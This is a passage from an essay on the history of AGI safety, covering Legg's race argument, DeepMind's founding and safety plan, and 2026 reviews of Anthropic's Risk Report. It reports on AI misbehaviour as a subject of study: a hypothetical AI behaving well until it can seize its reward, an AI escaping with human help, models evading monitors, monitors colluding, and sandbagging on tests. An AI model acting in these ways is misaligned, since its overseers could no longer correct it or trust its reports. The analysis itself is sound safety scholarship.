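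Legg answered that doing better than the competition might not be hard. Most AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about AGI safety was "nuts", even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one that "will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because nobody had considered safety. He wanted to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI, since it was likely to be the one that mattered.

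The argument turns on how much safer his machine would be. If a group has probability *f* of arriving first and *s* of a good result when it does, and its rivals have probability *r* of a good result, then:

P(good result) = *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *r*

Suppose the rivals' *r* is 5 per cent. A very cautious group with a 1 per cent chance of winning and a 90 per cent chance of a good result if it wins gives humanity a total chance of about 5.9 per cent. A faster group with a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of a good result if it wins raises the total to 8 per cent, so Legg's strategy is better. But if the faster group's chance of a good result is only 6 per cent, the total is 5.2 per cent and caution is better.

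Nesov thought the second case was closer to the truth. He compared safety to a 150-bit key of which someone has found the first 100 bits. Finding another 10 reduces the number of possible keys from about 10¹⁵ to 10¹², but the chance of guessing the right one is still only about one in a trillion, so the extra bits don't help without the remaining 40. Legg was treating safety more like the brakes on a car, where each improvement prevents some accidents. Neither had evidence about which comparison was right, and the race argument is strong only if Legg's was right.

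Legg also told Yudkowsky that if his group was unlikely to be first, its work was "unlikely to affect the future of humanity". This overlooks a possibility that a commenter had already raised, which was that someone else might build the AGI just as Yudkowsky finished the theory, and the two might be combined. A theory can protect people even if someone other than its inventor builds AGI first, provided that the builder uses it.

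### From a Halloween talk to DeepMind

After his doctorate, Legg studied the brain as a postdoctoral researcher at University College London's Gatsby Unit. On 31 October 2009 he gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College, ending with what he called the Halloween Scenario. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that the scenario assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms explaining deep belief networks (a kind of neural network), and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

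Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and the promising ones would gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. The one big problem Legg saw was that there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI". One of Wood's readers thought people could probably create Friendly AI only once they understood AGI, which might be too late. That comment combines both of Legg's objections to Yudkowsky, and if both are right, the outlook is bad.

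Much of the scenario came true. In 2022, supercomputers reached the speed he had expected. By then, many companies were building powerful neural networks, and nobody had a practical theory of Friendly AI. However, the companies trained the most general networks mainly on text and did not closely copy the brain.

Legg founded DeepMind the year after the talk. At the end of 2011 he wrote that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years that would have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language mostly for itself. DeepMind's nearest equivalent, Gato, did not appear until 2022. It was a single network that could play video games, describe pictures, chat and control a robot arm.

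So Legg started the company believing human-level AGI might be about 15 years away and that nobody would know how to make it safe in time. His 2008 comments supply a justification for building it anyway, which is that a founder who takes the danger seriously can make the first machine safer than his rivals would. They do not prove that this was his motive in 2010, since an ambitious researcher has other reasons to start a company. Any founder who thinks he is more careful than the others can use the same justification, and if several act on it, they create the race they each cite as a reason to join.

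Legg's earlier employers had struggled to pay for their research. DeepMind did not have that problem for long, because Google bought it in 2014. Legg stayed after the sale. Business failure was now much less likely, but it was still uncertain whether the machines would work and what they would do.

### Four ways to cause severe harm

Legg is one of 30 authors of Google DeepMind's plan for dealing with those questions. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider harms large enough to significantly damage humanity, from an AI that equals or exceeds the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They divide the harms into four kinds, each of which resembles something in the earlier cases:

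| Kind of harm | How it happens | A similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to do harm that its developer did not intend | Goertzel's fear of evil people using AI |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend | Yudkowsky's selfish AI that feeds its programmer a false theory |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realising it | OmegaCLAW damaging its own code, on a tiny scale |
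| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AIs interact badly, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm | De Garis's war between Cosmists and Terrans |

The division depends mainly on who has bad intentions, because that determines the remedy. For example, a company can refuse a malicious user access to a dangerous ability, but this does not help if the AI itself is the problem. An event can belong to two kinds, as when a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help it escape.

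Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary testing to prevent most mistakes, and think structural risks often need new norms or institutions that one developer cannot create. They therefore leave the risk of a war like the one de Garis predicted to governments and others, although they call governance at least as important as the technical work. They also postpone work on goal drift, as Goertzel did in 2002.

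### Learning from weaker systems

The DeepMind plan relies on an assumption that Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, which is that general abilities will not jump suddenly if developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. If this holds, developers can test their safety methods on today's systems, find the faults, and prepare for the next few steps without having to control an arbitrarily powerful machine.

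This resembles Goertzel's plan to study early AGIs, but Shah and colleagues do not assume that progress will be slow. They think AI might automate research and so speed up its own development. Progress could be just as continuous if each step took two weeks instead of two years, but people would have less time to study the results and could miss a problem before the next step. Shah and colleagues may therefore hand some of the safety work to AI systems, whose reliability people would then have to check.

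An AI's behaviour can also change suddenly while its ability grows gradually. The AI in the earlier example, which behaves well until it has more than an 80 per cent chance of seizing its reward, would stop behaving well when that chance rose from 79 to 81 per cent. Besides ordinary tests, Shah and colleagues propose having one copy of a model point out flaws in another's answers, and making a model try to cause harm to see whether the safeguards stop it.

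They also have a plan in case the training fails, which is to treat the model like an untrustworthy employee, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. If training prevents 90 per cent of dangerous actions and monitoring independently catches 90 per cent of the rest, only 1 per cent get through. But a clever model might choose the actions its monitor is worst at catching, and an AI monitor might choose not to report them. The paper acknowledges this second danger, which it calls collusion.

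Legg's old objection to waiting for theory also appears in the plan. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they write that some approaches that might give stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time. They mainly choose methods that developers can apply quickly to existing systems, and recommend formal methods and similar approaches as longer-term work. Unlike the young Legg, they have concrete models to work on, but they call their approach a research agenda and not a solution.

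### Safe because it is too weak?

Shah and colleagues described several arguments a developer could use to show that an AI is not dangerously misaligned. The simplest is that the AI could not cause severe harm even if it tried. They considered this argument suitable for the models of 2025 but warned that it might "stop applying soon".

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was still using a related argument in August 2026. The first claim about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another part of the case draws on experience with earlier models, much as the DeepMind plan does. But Anthropic acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make earlier models a poor guide.

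In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

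This is the argument that a weak machine can do little harm, whatever its goals. Yudkowsky had reasoned the same way when he considered Goertzel harmless only because he did not expect him to succeed.

But Yudkowsky was judging a man's prospects, whereas METR was judging machines that already worked and had millions of users. Those machines were only partly incapable, and their makers were trying hard to make them more capable. Goertzel's critics could also expect years of warning if his program began to improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published 16 days after the misalignment review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

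An evaluator also has to be able to measure what a model cannot do. Later that November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. A model that deliberately did badly on tests would make this harder still, and Anthropic lists such "sandbagging" among the threats in its report. Nobody had to consider that possibility when Webmind ran slowly.
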